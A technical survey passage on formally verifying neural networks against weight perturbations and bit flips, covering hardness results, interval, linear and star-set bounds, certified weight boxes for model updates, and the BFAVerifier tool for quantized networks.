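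Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that this hope fails for neural networks. An adversary chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise then changes every weight and bias. The verifier is given the resulting weights and must determine whether any input in a box gives an output above a threshold. Soltanalian proves that, unless BPP contains NP, no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time for every choice the adversary can make. BPP is the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error, and few researchers believe that it contains NP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, original weights between −1 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/2048.

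The proof needs networks that stay hard to verify despite noise. It uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be satisfied at once from formulas in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses. Soltanalian turns a formula with m clauses into a network with four ReLUs per clause, whose largest output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. That output is 20m/60 for a satisfiable formula and at most 18m/60 for a formula of the second kind. A threshold of 19m/60 therefore leaves a margin of m/60, or about 0.017m, on both sides.

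The noise also has more effect in larger networks, which have more weights to disturb, but its total effect on the output averages at most about 0.009m, well below the margin. The chance that it changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), which is less than 0.04% for the formulas in the proof because m, the number of clauses, is at least 64. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore solve an NP-hard problem almost every time.

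The proof needs the large margin. Soltanalian also tested networks of many identical blocks where only one block decides the answer, so the margin stays constant as the network grows. With one block, the proof's error bound guaranteed the right answer in half of the random draws at a noise level of about 0.00115. With 128 blocks, the noise had to be about 136 times smaller for the same guarantee. Noise can therefore erase the answer to an ordinary hard example, so the proof needs Håstad's theorem and not just the NP-completeness of 3SAT.

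Neither Soltanalian's theorem nor Wurm's implies the other. In Soltanalian's model, the noise comes first and the verifier then checks one network with known weights, whereas in Wurm's the weights remain unknown and the proof must cover every network in the box.

The difference corresponds to two ways of certifying analog chips. A manufacturer could measure the weights on each finished chip and run an ordinary input check on it, or prove once that every chip within tolerance is safe. Measuring each chip avoids the difficulty caused by shared weights, because the measured weights are constants, but it requires a separate proof for each chip and ignores later drift and read noise. Soltanalian's theorem shows that random manufacturing errors do not guarantee quick checks on these chips. The theorem applies to adversarially chosen networks and does not predict how long a check will take on a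 trained network. It also does not rule out fast methods for restricted families, such as networks with few undecided neurons.

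## Faster methods that bound the effect of weight changes

Because an exact solver can take exponential time, faster methods solve a relaxation, which is a looser version of the constraints. If the relaxation has no solution, the network is proved safe. If it has one, the result is "unknown", because that solution may not satisfy the original constraints. The running time of these methods grows polynomially with the size of the network, and some can handle a layer with a hundred million uncertain weights. An engineer can run a fast method first and send only the "unknown" cases to an exact solver.

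### What interval propagation loses on a fixed input

Interval propagation is the fastest of these methods. It takes at most four times as long as running the network once, according to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues. When the input is fixed, it starts to lose precision in the second hidden layer.

To see this, fix the input at 1 and put one extra neuron in front of the small network from the earlier sections, so that its activation a replaces x:

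a = ReLU(w),  h₁ = ReLU(2a),  h₂ = ReLU(a),  y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose w can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and the other weights are exact. Then y = 2a − a = a, so the largest output is 1.1. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2.2 for h₁ and a lower bound of 0.9 for h₂, so its upper bound for y is 1.3. This bound uses a = 1.1 for one neuron and a = 0.9 for the other, although both receive the same a.

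If all five weights can vary by 0.1, the largest output is 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65, because the small network multiplies its input by at most 1.5. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.1 × 2.31 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.812. If outputs of 1.7 or more are dangerous, the exact system can prove the family safe, but interval propagation cannot. This overestimate can recur at every layer of a deeper network.

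### Linear bounds

Weng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), reduce this loss by bounding each output with a linear function of the weights instead of a single number. They begin with the case where the weights of only one layer vary. The activations c₁, …, cₘ entering that layer are then known numbers, and each of its pre-activations is linear in the weights. Later ReLUs break this linearity if their sign is undecided. For a pre-activation z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, Weng and colleagues therefore enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

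sz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ s(z − l),  where s = u/(u − l).

They work backwards from the output. Where a larger activation would raise the output, they replace the ReLU with its upper line, and where it would lower the output, they use the lower line. The result is an upper bound of the form

y ≤ λ₁z₁ + … + λₙzₙ + constant,

where z₁, …, zₙ are the pre-activations of the varying layer. With exact biases, each of them can move by at most ε(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|), the slack from the exact encoding. Over the whole weight box, the bound can therefore exceed its value at the nominal weights by at most

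ε(|λ₁| + … + |λₙ|)(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|).

A similar formula gives a lower bound, and neither formula needs a solver. In the example where only w varies, both later neurons are always active, so λ is 2 − 1 = 1 and the upper bound is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, which is exact.

Weng and colleagues certify a classification by checking that the lower bound on the correct score is above the upper bound on every other score. They find the largest certified radius by bisection. As in the loan example, bounding the scores separately can make the check too strict.

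If a second layer varies too, its weights multiply activations that already depend on uncertain weights, and the bounds are no longer linear. From that layer on, the method falls back on interval propagation. (The printed lower bound for this case has a plus sign before its last term where a minus sign belongs. For a weight of 1, an activation of exactly 1 and a radius of 0.1, it gives a lower bound of 1.1 instead of 0.9, so a program that copied it could certify unsafe networks.)

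The certified radii shrink quickly with distance from the output. For a ten-layer digit classifier, Weng and colleagues certified a radius of 0.0083 in the last layer but only 0.000002 in the seventh. They compared these radii with an attack that alters one layer to make the network misclassify chosen images. The attack's largest weight change was 0.073 in the last layer and 0.042 in the seventh. They conclude that earlier layers are more vulnerable. However, the certified radius fell by a factor of about 4,000, while the attack's largest weight change fell by less than half. Most of the drop in the radius therefore probably comes from the bounds, which get looser with every ReLU between the varying layer and the output.

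### Bounds from the size of the weights

*Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses an even simpler bound on how much the margin, one class's score minus another's, can change when the weights of layer N vary by ε.

Each pre-activation in that layer moves by at most its slack, ε‖c‖₁, where ‖c‖₁ is short for |c₁| + … + |cₘ|. A ReLU never increases the difference between two values. Each later hidden layer i multiplies the largest change by at most Rᵢ, the largest sum of absolute weights into any one of its neurons. For a network with L layers, the margin therefore changes by at most

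ε‖c‖₁ × Rₙ₊₁ × … × R_{L−1} × D  (with n = N),

where D is the sum of the absolute differences between the two classes' output weights. If the last layer itself varies, the limit is 2ε‖c‖₁.

In the example, y is the margin between two classes with scores h₁ and h₂. If only w varies, ε‖c‖₁ is 0.1, R is 2 and D is 1 + 1 = 2, so the margin can rise by at most 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, to 1.4. This bound is looser than interval propagation's 1.3 because the formula ignores the signs of the weights. In a deep network, the product of the R's can become very large.

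Because the formula is so simple, a developer can add it to the training objective as a penalty. Tsai and colleagues did this for a small digit classifier, together with a penalty on large weights. They then attacked the weights with increasing strength and plotted the remaining accuracy. The area under this curve was about twice as large as with ordinary training.

Tsai and colleagues also give a bound for several varying layers, but it can fail. The bound adds up the layers' contributions, and calculating each one requires the largest possible sum of the activations entering that layer. They calculate this sum by raising every earlier weight by its radius. But if a later weight is negative, raising an earlier one can make an activation smaller.

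For example, suppose an input of 1 feeds two neurons through weights of 1 with radius 0.1. These neurons feed a third through exact weights of 10 and −10, and the third feeds two class scores through weights of 1 and 0 with radius 0.5. Raising both first-layer weights to 1.1 leaves the third neuron's activation at 0, so the formula gives an upper bound of 2 on the margin. But first-layer weights of 1.1 and 0.9 raise that activation to 2, and output weights of 1.5 and −0.5 then give scores of 3 and −1, a margin of 4. Using the largest activations from interval propagation corrects the bound to exactly 4.

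### Star sets and perturbed weights

Zubair, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ModelStar*, track how all the neurons depend on the same uncertain weights. Their method, also called ModelStar, describes the possible values of a layer by a star set, which contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients α₁, …, αₘ satisfy a given list of linear inequalities. The point c is the centre, and each vector v, together with its coefficient, is a generator. With c = (0, 0), v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), for instance, the inequalities α₁ ≥ 0, α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ + α₂ ≤ 1 describe a triangle. To pass a star set through a layer with fixed weights, one applies the weights to c and to every v, and adds the bias to c. The inequalities stay the same and nothing is lost.

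Each uncertain weight becomes a generator of a star set. Suppose the activations entering a layer are known, and the weight from activation cᵢ to neuron k changes by α, where α is between −ε and ε. The pre-activation of neuron k then changes by αcᵢ, and the others stay the same. The generator is therefore a vector with cᵢ in position k and zeros elsewhere, and α is its coefficient. Because the pre-activations are linear in the weights, the star set contains exactly the pre-activations that some choice of permitted weights can produce.

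In the example where only w varies, a = 1 + α. The next layer turns this into (h₁, h₂) = (2, 1) + α(2, 1), and the output is y = 1 + α. Both neurons depend on the same α, so the maximum is 1.1.

Using one generator per weight would soon produce too many. The first layer of the digit classifier in the paper's main test has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 neurons. The weights into a neuron affect only that neuron's pre-activation, so Zubair and colleagues merge the generators for those weights into one without losing precision. This leaves 1,024 generators, each with a coefficient that covers its neuron's slack.

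The approximation begins at the ReLUs. ModelStar passes neurons with a known sign through exactly. For an undecided neuron, it adds a variable for the activation a and confines it to the triangle that the MILP constraints allow when d can be a fraction:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is tighter than the parallel lines of Weng and colleagues. If z lies between −1 and 1, their lines allow an activation of −0.5 at z = −1, although a ReLU's output can never be negative. The triangle allows only 0 there. In exchange, ModelStar has to solve linear programmes to find l and u for the neurons, and then more to test whether the output set touches the unsafe region.

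### Convolutions

A convolution layer is also linear in its weights when its input is known, so the same construction works. Each filter weight affects many positions, so its generator is an image showing how much the output at each position changes with the weight. The generator has a single coefficient, which keeps the weight's value the same at every position. In the earlier example of an image whose pixels are all 1, the differences between neighbouring outputs correctly stay at zero, while weight elimination would let them reach 0.18.

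When a convolution layer has too many weights for this, Zubair and colleagues replace the star set with a box that has one generator per neuron, which again lets each position vary independently. They used the box for three of the five convolution layers in a digit classifier, and perturbed one layer at a time for 20 images. Radii are percentages of the difference between the layer's smallest and largest weights.

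| Convolution layer | Weights | Neurons | Initial set | Radius at which all 20 images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 6,272 | Exact | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1,152 | 3,136 | Exact | 0.2% |
| 3 | 4,608 | 1,568 | Box | About 0.05% |
| 4 | 18,432 | 3,136 | Box | About 0.04% |
| 5 | 73,728 | 6,272 | Box | About 0.03% |

Zubair and colleagues attribute the drop after the second layer mainly to the box. The number of inputs per neuron also matters. Each neuron in the fifth layer adds up 576 weighted inputs, compared with nine in the first, so the same radius can change the sum much more.

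### Several varying layers

If a second layer varies, ModelStar has to multiply one uncertain quantity by another. In the example, the first neuron's activation is 1 + α, and the next weight is 2 + β. Their product is

2 + 2α + β + αβ.

Because the last term is not linear, ModelStar replaces it with a new variable γ between −0.01 and 0.01, which it treats as independent of α and β. Doing this for m incoming generators and q uncertain weights would add mq variables, so ModelStar merges them into one per neuron. A layer with n neurons that receives m generators therefore outputs at most m + n + q.

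For the example with all five weights varying, ModelStar computes an upper bound of 1.672 on the output, where the true maximum is 1.65. ModelStar can therefore prove that no output reaches 1.7, which interval propagation can't do because its upper bound is 1.812.

Weight elimination could remove this small error in fully connected layers. Instead of multiplying α by β, it would add to each pre-activation a deviation e bounded by the slack, here −0.1a ≤ e ≤ 0.1a. Since a is linear in the existing coefficients and never negative, these are linear inequalities, which star sets allow. Each layer would then need n new generators instead of n + q, and the maximum in the example would be exactly 1.65. The ReLU triangles would be the only remaining approximation. ModelStar does not do this, but it seems a fairly simple improvement.

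### How much more ModelStar can verify

Zubair and colleagues compared ModelStar mainly with the linear bounds of Weng and colleagues. The original code for those bounds was unavailable, so Zubair's team wrote its own. Their main test used a digit classifier with five fully connected hidden layers and 200 images it classifies correctly. They also tested the three fully connected layers of VGG19, a large image classifier. The last row of the table comes from a later run in *NNV3*, which includes ModelStar.

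| Network and varying weights | Radius, as a share of the weight range | ModelStar | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first layer | 0.03% | 189 of 200 | 52 of 200 |
| Digits, third and fourth layers | Some radii up to 0.03% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| VGG19, first fully connected layer | 0.01% | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Digits, fourth layer | 0.2% | 69 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The paper's abstract reports up to 60% more verified samples than existing methods, but the first row shows a larger gain, of 68.5 percentage points. The norm-based bounds of Tsai and colleagues never verified more images than ModelStar in the single-layer tests. Zubair and colleagues left those bounds out of the two-layer tests, writing that Tsai and colleagues offer none for several layers. Tsai and colleagues do offer one, the faulty bound described above.

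The radii are small in practical terms. Rounding a layer's weights to 8 bits can move each one by about 0.2% of the range, so the 0.03% radius in the first row covers rounding to 11 bits but not to 8. The radius in the last row covers 8-bit rounding of one layer, but 31 of the 100 images remain "unknown".

ModelStar was also slower than the linear bounds in many of the tests. It took seconds per image for one layer of the digit classifier. For the first fully connected layer of VGG19, which has 103 million weights, it took an average of two hours per image at a radius of 1%, on a machine with 64 processor cores and 512 GB of memory. Zubair and colleagues did not perturb VGG19's convolution layers because the linear programmes would have needed too much time and memory.

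All these experiments fix the input. The standard safety properties for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, cover ranges of inputs, but Zubair and colleagues tested only the midpoint of each range. If the input also varied, even the first layer would multiply uncertain inputs by uncertain weights, causing the same loss of precision as a second layer with varying weights.

### The smallest change that alters an output

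One can also start from a wrong output and ask how much the weights would have to change to produce it. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, answer this with a formula for changes to a single layer. Let c be the vector of activations entering the layer, and let Δz be the change in its pre-activations that would produce the new output. For one input, the smallest weight change that works has length

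‖Δz‖ / ‖c‖,

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. It changes the weight from cᵢ to neuron k by Δzₖcᵢ/‖c‖², so weights on large activations change the most.

For example, the last layer of the small network receives activations of 2 and 1 and outputs 1. Raising the output to 1.4 requires a Δz of 0.4. The shortest weight change that achieves this adds 0.16 to the first weight and 0.08 to the second, and has length 0.4/√5, or about 0.18. A weight box limits the largest change to any single weight instead of the length. Changing both weights equally keeps that largest change as small as possible, at 0.4/3, or about 0.133. The slack reaches 0.4 at this radius.

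The formula assumes that the later layers are invertible near the current values, so that the new output determines Δz. Evans and Tanner tested it on a five-layer network with leaky ReLU, which is invertible, unlike ReLU. They trained one layer at a time to change the class of a point while keeping the weight change small. Every successful change was at least as large as the minimum the formula predicted. The closest had a length of 0.110, compared with a predicted minimum of 0.104.

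The formula alone does not give a safe radius for a classifier, because it finds the smallest weight change that produces one particular output. Many outputs give the wrong class, and some may require a smaller change. For the last layer, one can directly identify the wrong-class output that requires the smallest change, but this is much harder for earlier layers.

Their second result is a lower bound that holds for every wrong output and any number of layers. Let γ be the margin between the correct score and the next highest, and suppose that the outputs never change by more than L times the length of the weight change. To change the class, the weight change must then have a length of at least

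γ / (√2 L).

For a weight box, one can instead measure the largest change to any single weight. The √2 then becomes 2, and one must measure L the same way.

A valid L is hard to find. If several layers vary, the output contains products such as w₁w₂, which change faster as the weights grow, so L must hold throughout the region to be certified. For the image classifier ResNet-18, Evans and Tanner only estimated L at the trained weights. Their estimate of 564 and a margin of 2.55 give a threshold of about 0.0032. As they set more weights to zero, the image's predicted class changed only when the weight change reached a length of 0.0914, about 29 times the threshold. This result is consistent with the bound but is not a certificate, since L could be larger at other weights in the region.

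Evans and Tanner also found that, in a ten-layer linear network, changing more layers together required a smaller total change. An engineer therefore cannot combine separate certificates for each layer into one for the whole network, which limits the use of the single-layer results above.

### Certified boxes for model updates

Once a developer has a certified weight box, they can check a retrained model just by comparing each weight with its interval. If a weight's interval is [0.9, 1.1] and retraining changes it to 1.3, the developer can set it to 1.1. When every weight is inside its interval, the model is certified without another run of the verifier. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, US Food and Drug Administration guidelines allow planned updates to models in medical devices if the maker can show in advance that the updates are safe.

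Any of the sound methods above could supply the box. A box with one radius for all weights may be too small for useful retraining, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues give each weight its own lower and upper limit. They use gradient methods to make the box as large as possible while interval propagation still proves a required accuracy. The search may end slightly outside the permitted region, so they check the final box again.

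The guarantee is a lower bound on the average task accuracy of every network in the box. For each test example, interval propagation checks whether any network in the box might misclassify it. The bound is the share of examples for which it rules this out. This bound can be too low because weights that fail on one example may be right on another, yet both examples count as failures. This is another case of shared weights, since a network uses the same weights for every example.

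A finite test set adds some statistical uncertainty. For 99% confidence in the accuracy on new data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, requires subtracting about 4.8 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 1.5 points with 10,000. The examples must be drawn independently from the same source as the new data, and the developer must not have used them to choose the box.

If the model learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and later updates must stay in the overlap of all the boxes. This overlap can only shrink, so the model gradually loses room to learn.

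The largest box is not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their search kept enlarging the box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights needed for the next task stayed almost fixed. They therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them later. A small amount of data from the next task helps even more. In a test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% with an ordinary box and 73% when they used such data to decide which weights to free and froze the remaining 82.5% of the weights.

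The loose bounds from interval propagation limit the method in deep networks. A small interval in an early layer widens so much by the output that the search may allow early weights almost no change. On ResNet-18, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues updated only the last layer after the first task. For hate-speech detection, they trained a single linear layer on the fixed outputs of large language models and certified its accuracy on the first dataset before updating it on others. The guarantees were useful in this setting, but fine-tuning usually changes many layers of a language model, and these experiments do not show that a box covering all of those layers would be large enough for the model to learn.

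## Bit flips in networks with whole-number weights

A weight box suits small errors that can affect every weight at once. A flipped memory bit changes only one weight, but the change can exceed the largest weight in the layer. A useful proof against bit flips therefore has to describe the possible changes more precisely than a box does.

### What one flipped bit does

To save memory, many devices store weights as whole numbers and multiply them by a fixed step size when they run the network. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a common version of this scheme in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*. For 8-bit numbers, the step size is the largest absolute weight or bias in the layer divided by 127. If the largest is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and the device stores a weight of 0.85 as 85.

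Computers usually store signed whole numbers in a format called two's complement. In an 8-bit number, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the number is the sum of the bits that are switched on. Since 85 = 64 + 16 + 4 + 1, its bits are 01010101. Flipping a 1 to 0 subtracts the bit's worth, and flipping a 0 to 1 adds it. (The paper's printed formula leaves out the second-highest bit, so it would read 85 as 21.)

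| Worth of the flipped bit | 85 becomes | The weight 0.85 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 93 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 69 | 0.69 |
| 32 | 117 | 1.17 |
| 64 | 21 | 0.21 |
| −128 | −43 | −0.43 |

The smallest interval that covers these eight results runs from −43 to 117 and contains 161 whole numbers, most of which no single flip can produce. It also contains zero, as the interval for any weight does, because flipping the top bit always turns a negative number into a nonnegative one or the reverse. A weight box wide enough for any single flip therefore contains the network whose weights and biases are all zero. That network gives the same output for every input, so hardly any useful property holds for the whole box.

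Floating-point weights are even more fragile. Flipping one bit in the exponent of a 32-bit number can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, which is about 3 × 10³⁷. Zhang and colleagues think attackers can almost always break such networks, so they consider demonstrating attacks more useful than attempting proofs.

### A limit on how many weights change

In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly accesses rows of memory until charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The attacker does not fully control how many bits flip or where, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an attack changes at most m parameters (weights or biases) and at most n bits in each. By default, m is 1.

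Flipping a single bit can plant a backdoor in an image classifier, making it give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. In *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025), the attack worked 98.9% of the time on average, with no average loss of accuracy on normal images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it. A safety proof would rule out such an attack only if the set of allowed inputs included images with the pattern.

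Limiting the number of faults makes the weights depend on each other, because once the limit is reached, the remaining weights must keep their stored values. Suppose at most one of the four weights in the small network from the earlier sections can be off by 0.1. The largest output is then 1.2, which requires x = 1 and v₁ = 1.1. Weight elimination still gives 1.5, because it allows all four weights to change. If outputs of 1.4 or more are dangerous, weight elimination raises a false alarm.

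We can make weight elimination exact again by giving each parameter k a 0/1 variable δₖ, multiplying the parameter's radius by δₖ, and requiring the δ's to add up to at most m. Any choice of δ's leaves an ordinary weight box in which most radii are zero, so Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues applies. The digit classifier whose unknowns we counted earlier would need 89,610 of these variables, one per parameter.

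This version still lets a weight take any value in its interval. Bit flips allow only a finite list of values, which makes the problem simpler in theory. Once we guess which bits flip, every weight is a constant and only an ordinary input check remains. Deciding whether a harmful set of flips exists is therefore in NP, even in networks that share weights. Wurm lists bit-flip attacks among the faults that make verification ∃ℝ-complete, but that result depends on weights that vary continuously.

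Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. To show that it is hard, they put several copies of a network side by side and count the result as unsafe only if every copy gives an unsafe output. The faults cannot reach all the copies, so they make no difference, and the problem reduces to an ordinary input check. (The paper uses n + 1 copies, but the argument needs m + 1, since each faulty parameter can spoil a different copy. This doesn't matter when m is 1.)

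### How many networks a naive check must visit

Because the list is finite, a simple method is to build every possible faulty network and run an input verifier on each. The numbers below are for the digit classifier, with 8 bits per parameter.

| Fault | Faulty networks |
|---|---|
| One flipped bit | 716,880 |
| Up to two flipped bits in one parameter | 3,225,960 |
| Up to four flipped bits in one parameter | 14,516,820 |
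| One flipped bit in each of two parameters | About 257 billion |

The last number is so large because there are about 4 billion pairs of parameters, and each pair allows 8 × 8 = 64 combinations of flips. If one check took a hundredth of a second, checking all the single flips would take two hours, but checking all the faults in two parameters would take about 81 years.

### Bounding all the values of one parameter together

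BFAVerifier, built by Zhang and colleagues, checks many values of a parameter at the same time. It takes one parameter at a time, replaces the stored number with an interval that contains every value the permitted flips could produce, and keeps the other parameters fixed. If the resulting bounds on the output rule out an unsafe result, that parameter is safe. Otherwise, the tool lists it for an exact solver to check. An interval is useful here, although a weight box was not, because only one parameter varies at a time.

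SymPoly, which computes the bounds, extends an input verifier called DeepPoly. Like the method of Weng and colleagues, DeepPoly encloses each undecided ReLU between two lines and works backwards from the output. Both methods use the upper line A(z) = u(z − l)/(u − l), but DeepPoly's lower line B(z) is either 0 or z, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines.

SymPoly must also bound the product of a ReLU's output and an uncertain weight w. If w lies between w₋ and w₊, the bounds depend on its sign:

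| Interval for w | Lower bound on w·ReLU(z) | Upper bound on w·ReLU(z) |
|---|---|---|
| w₋ ≥ 0 | w₋B(z) | w₊A(z) |
| w₊ ≤ 0 | w₋A(z) | w₊B(z) |
| w₋ < 0 < w₊ | w₋A(z) | w₊A(z) |

If the input can be positive or negative, its possible products with the weight form the bow tie described earlier, and SymPoly encloses it between two straight lines. For an input x between −1 and 1 and a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, these lines are x − 0.1 and x + 0.1. An uncertain bias is easier to handle because it only shifts the pre-activation up or down.

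The bounds are loosest when w can have either sign, so BFAVerifier splits the interval into a nonnegative part and a negative part and checks each separately. For 85, one part runs from 21 to 117 and the other contains only −43. Suppose the step is 0.01 and the weight multiplies an activation between 1 and 2, which is the next neuron's only input. Without the split, that neuron's pre-activation lies between −0.86 and 2.34, so its sign is undecided. With the split, the pre-activation lies between 0.21 and 2.34 in the first case, so the neuron is always active, and between −0.86 and −0.43 in the second, so it is always inactive. BFAVerifier therefore doesn't need to approximate the ReLU in either case.

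If an interval is still too wide for a proof, BFAVerifier splits it at the midpoint and shrinks each half to fit the values that flips can actually produce. The interval from 21 to 117 becomes one from 21 to 69 and another from 81 to 117, which drops the impossible values in between. BFAVerifier repeats this until every piece is proved safe or the result for a single value is still "unknown", at which point the check is no better than the naive method.

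### Letting a solver choose the fault

The parameters left on the list go to a MILP solver. Suppose the i-th of them has the stored value wᵢ and the possible faulty values wᵢ¹, …, wᵢᴿ, where R is 8 for single flips in an 8-bit number. For each faulty value there is a 0/1 variable δᵢʲ, which is 1 if parameter i takes its j-th faulty value. The constraints are

w̃ᵢ = wᵢ + (wᵢ¹ − wᵢ)δᵢ¹ + … + (wᵢᴿ − wᵢ)δᵢᴿ  for every i,

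and the sum of δᵢʲ over all i and j is 1.

The value that the network actually uses is w̃ᵢ. For the weight 85, in units of the step size, the first constraint is

w̃ = 85 − δ¹ + 2δ² − 4δ³ + 8δ⁴ − 16δ⁵ + 32δ⁶ − 64δ⁷ − 128δ⁸.

Exactly one δ in the whole system is 1, so the solver has to pick one parameter and one new value for it. This excludes the fault-free network, which must be checked separately or included by letting the δs sum to at most 1 instead of exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments only on input regions where the fault-free network was already robust.

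Each w̃ᵢ multiplies an activation c, so the system contains products of the form δc. If c lies between 0 and β, we can replace the product with a new variable g and four linear inequalities:

g ≥ 0,  g ≤ βδ,  g ≤ c,  g ≥ c − β(1 − δ).

The constraints force g to be 0 when δ is 0 and to equal c when δ is 1. The rest of the system is an ordinary input check, with a 0/1 variable for each undecided ReLU. The encoding is exact, and any solution identifies the parameter, its new value and an input that the damaged network gets wrong. It stays exact for a shared weight in a convolution, because every position can use the same δ's.

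The bounds leave the solver with a much smaller problem. The digit classifier would need 716,880 selection variables if every parameter were on the list. If the bounds rule out 99.9% of the parameters, about 90 remain, with 720 selection variables.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested digit classifiers with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and parameters of 4 or 8 bits, as well as 8-bit versions of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. They used retrained versions of the ACAS Xu networks because DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties on the originals, even without faults. Each task allowed up to one, two or four bit flips in a single parameter.

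BFAVerifier's bounds were compared with the naive method on up to 100 weights and 100 biases sampled from each layer of the digit classifiers. With 8-bit parameters, the naive method took about 488 hours on graphics processors and BFAVerifier took 15. With 4-bit parameters, the times were 73 and 14 hours. The naive method takes much longer at 8 bits because up to four flips can produce 162 faulty values for an 8-bit number but only 15 for a 4-bit one. BFAVerifier usually needs only a few intervals in either case.

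With the repeated halving, the faster method proved safe every parameter that the naive method did, plus up to 0.11% more. Without the halving, it failed on up to 0.59% of parameters that the naive method could prove safe.

The next table shows complete checks, in which any one parameter could be faulty. The first row covers a single flip on a fixed image, and the others combine all the settings. Each task had a one-hour time limit.

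| Networks | Tasks | Proved safe | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifiers, 8 bits | 120 | 51 (43%) | 69 (58%) | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, 8 bits | 165 | 14 (8%) | 133 (81%) | 18 (11%) |
| Digits, 3 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 316 (88%) | 10 (3%) | 34 (9%) |
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 neurons | 360 | 296 (82%) | 10 (3%) | 54 (15%) |

The ACAS Xu results are the most worrying, because in four of the five tasks BFAVerifier found a fault in a single parameter that broke a property the undamaged network satisfied. Very few parameters were responsible, as the bounds ruled out such faults in an average of 98.0% to 99.9% of the parameters for each property.

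Zhang and colleagues observe that larger networks seem more robust, and the last two rows support this, but the pattern doesn't always hold. In the first row, a network with five layers of 30 neurons was safe on all 20 images, but one with five layers of 50 neurons was unsafe on all 20. They also suggest that fewer bits make a network harder to attack. On the networks in the last two rows, BFAVerifier refuted 7 of 360 tasks at 4 bits and 13 of 360 at 8 bits, a difference too small to show whether this is true.

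Uncertain inputs caused most of the difficulty. In the last two rows, BFAVerifier solved all 480 tasks in which the image was fixed or each pixel could vary by at most 2 (presumably out of 255 brightness levels). All 88 unsolved tasks allowed each pixel to vary by up to 4. The solver settled more of these when it had up to four hours per task.

The method is less scalable than the range of 30 to 5,120 neurons suggests. The largest networks were used only in the comparison on sampled parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that no network with 512 or more neurons per layer could be fully checked within an hour, and one task on a network with three layers of 512 took about 14 hours. The largest networks they routinely checked in full had 500 hidden neurons and about 130,000 parameters.

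### Protecting the parameters that fail

The list of unproved parameters is useful even when a network is unsafe. It contains every parameter in which a permitted fault could be dangerous, and perhaps some harmless ones. If the hardware can guarantee that those parameters stay correct, the bounds prove that the network is safe against a fault in any other single parameter. For an ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters, this means protecting between a dozen and a few hundred for each property. Unproved parameters were more common in the early layers of ACAS Xu networks and in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers.

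Error-correcting codes can protect a network against bit flips by storing extra bits that reveal which data bits have changed. *SANAI* (2026) hides these extra bits inside less important weights of the same network, so they need no additional memory. In a test on an image classifier, nearly all the damage from flips came from 1% of the weights. Protecting the layers that held those weights, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95.0% even when 6% of the stored bits in those layers flipped. This accuracy was measured rather than proved, and the test assumed that the weights carrying the extra bits stayed intact.

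*From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) instead studies networks made of logic operations and lookup tables. If a table contains only zeros and ones, each bit flip changes one entry by the same amount, whereas flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes its value 128 times as much as flipping the lowest.

### Faults in several places

Proving that a network is safe against any single fault does not prove that it is safe against two at once. In the small network, no single error of 0.1 raises the output above 1.2, so every weight is safe on its own if the danger threshold is 1.3. But raising w₁ to 2.1 and v₁ to 1.1 together gives 2.31 − 1 = 1.31. A verifier for double faults therefore can't discard parameters that it has proved safe individually.

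The MILP constraints are easy to extend to bit flips in two parameters, by letting the δ's add up to at most 2 and those of any single parameter to at most 1. But without a way to discard parameters first, the digit classifier would need all 716,880 selection variables. Zhang and colleagues could instead run SymPoly on every pair of parameters, since it can handle several uncertain parameters at once. They leave open how to group the 4 billion pairs so that one check covers many of them.

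A single-fault proof covers only copies of a network with at most one flipped bit, so its usefulness depends on how often bits flip. *SANAI* assumes that each stored bit flips independently with some probability. The digit classifier has 716,880 bits, so about 84% of copies would have at most one flip if that probability were one in a million, and 99.8% would if it were one in ten million. At the 6% rate in the *SANAI* test, a copy would have about 43,000 flips.

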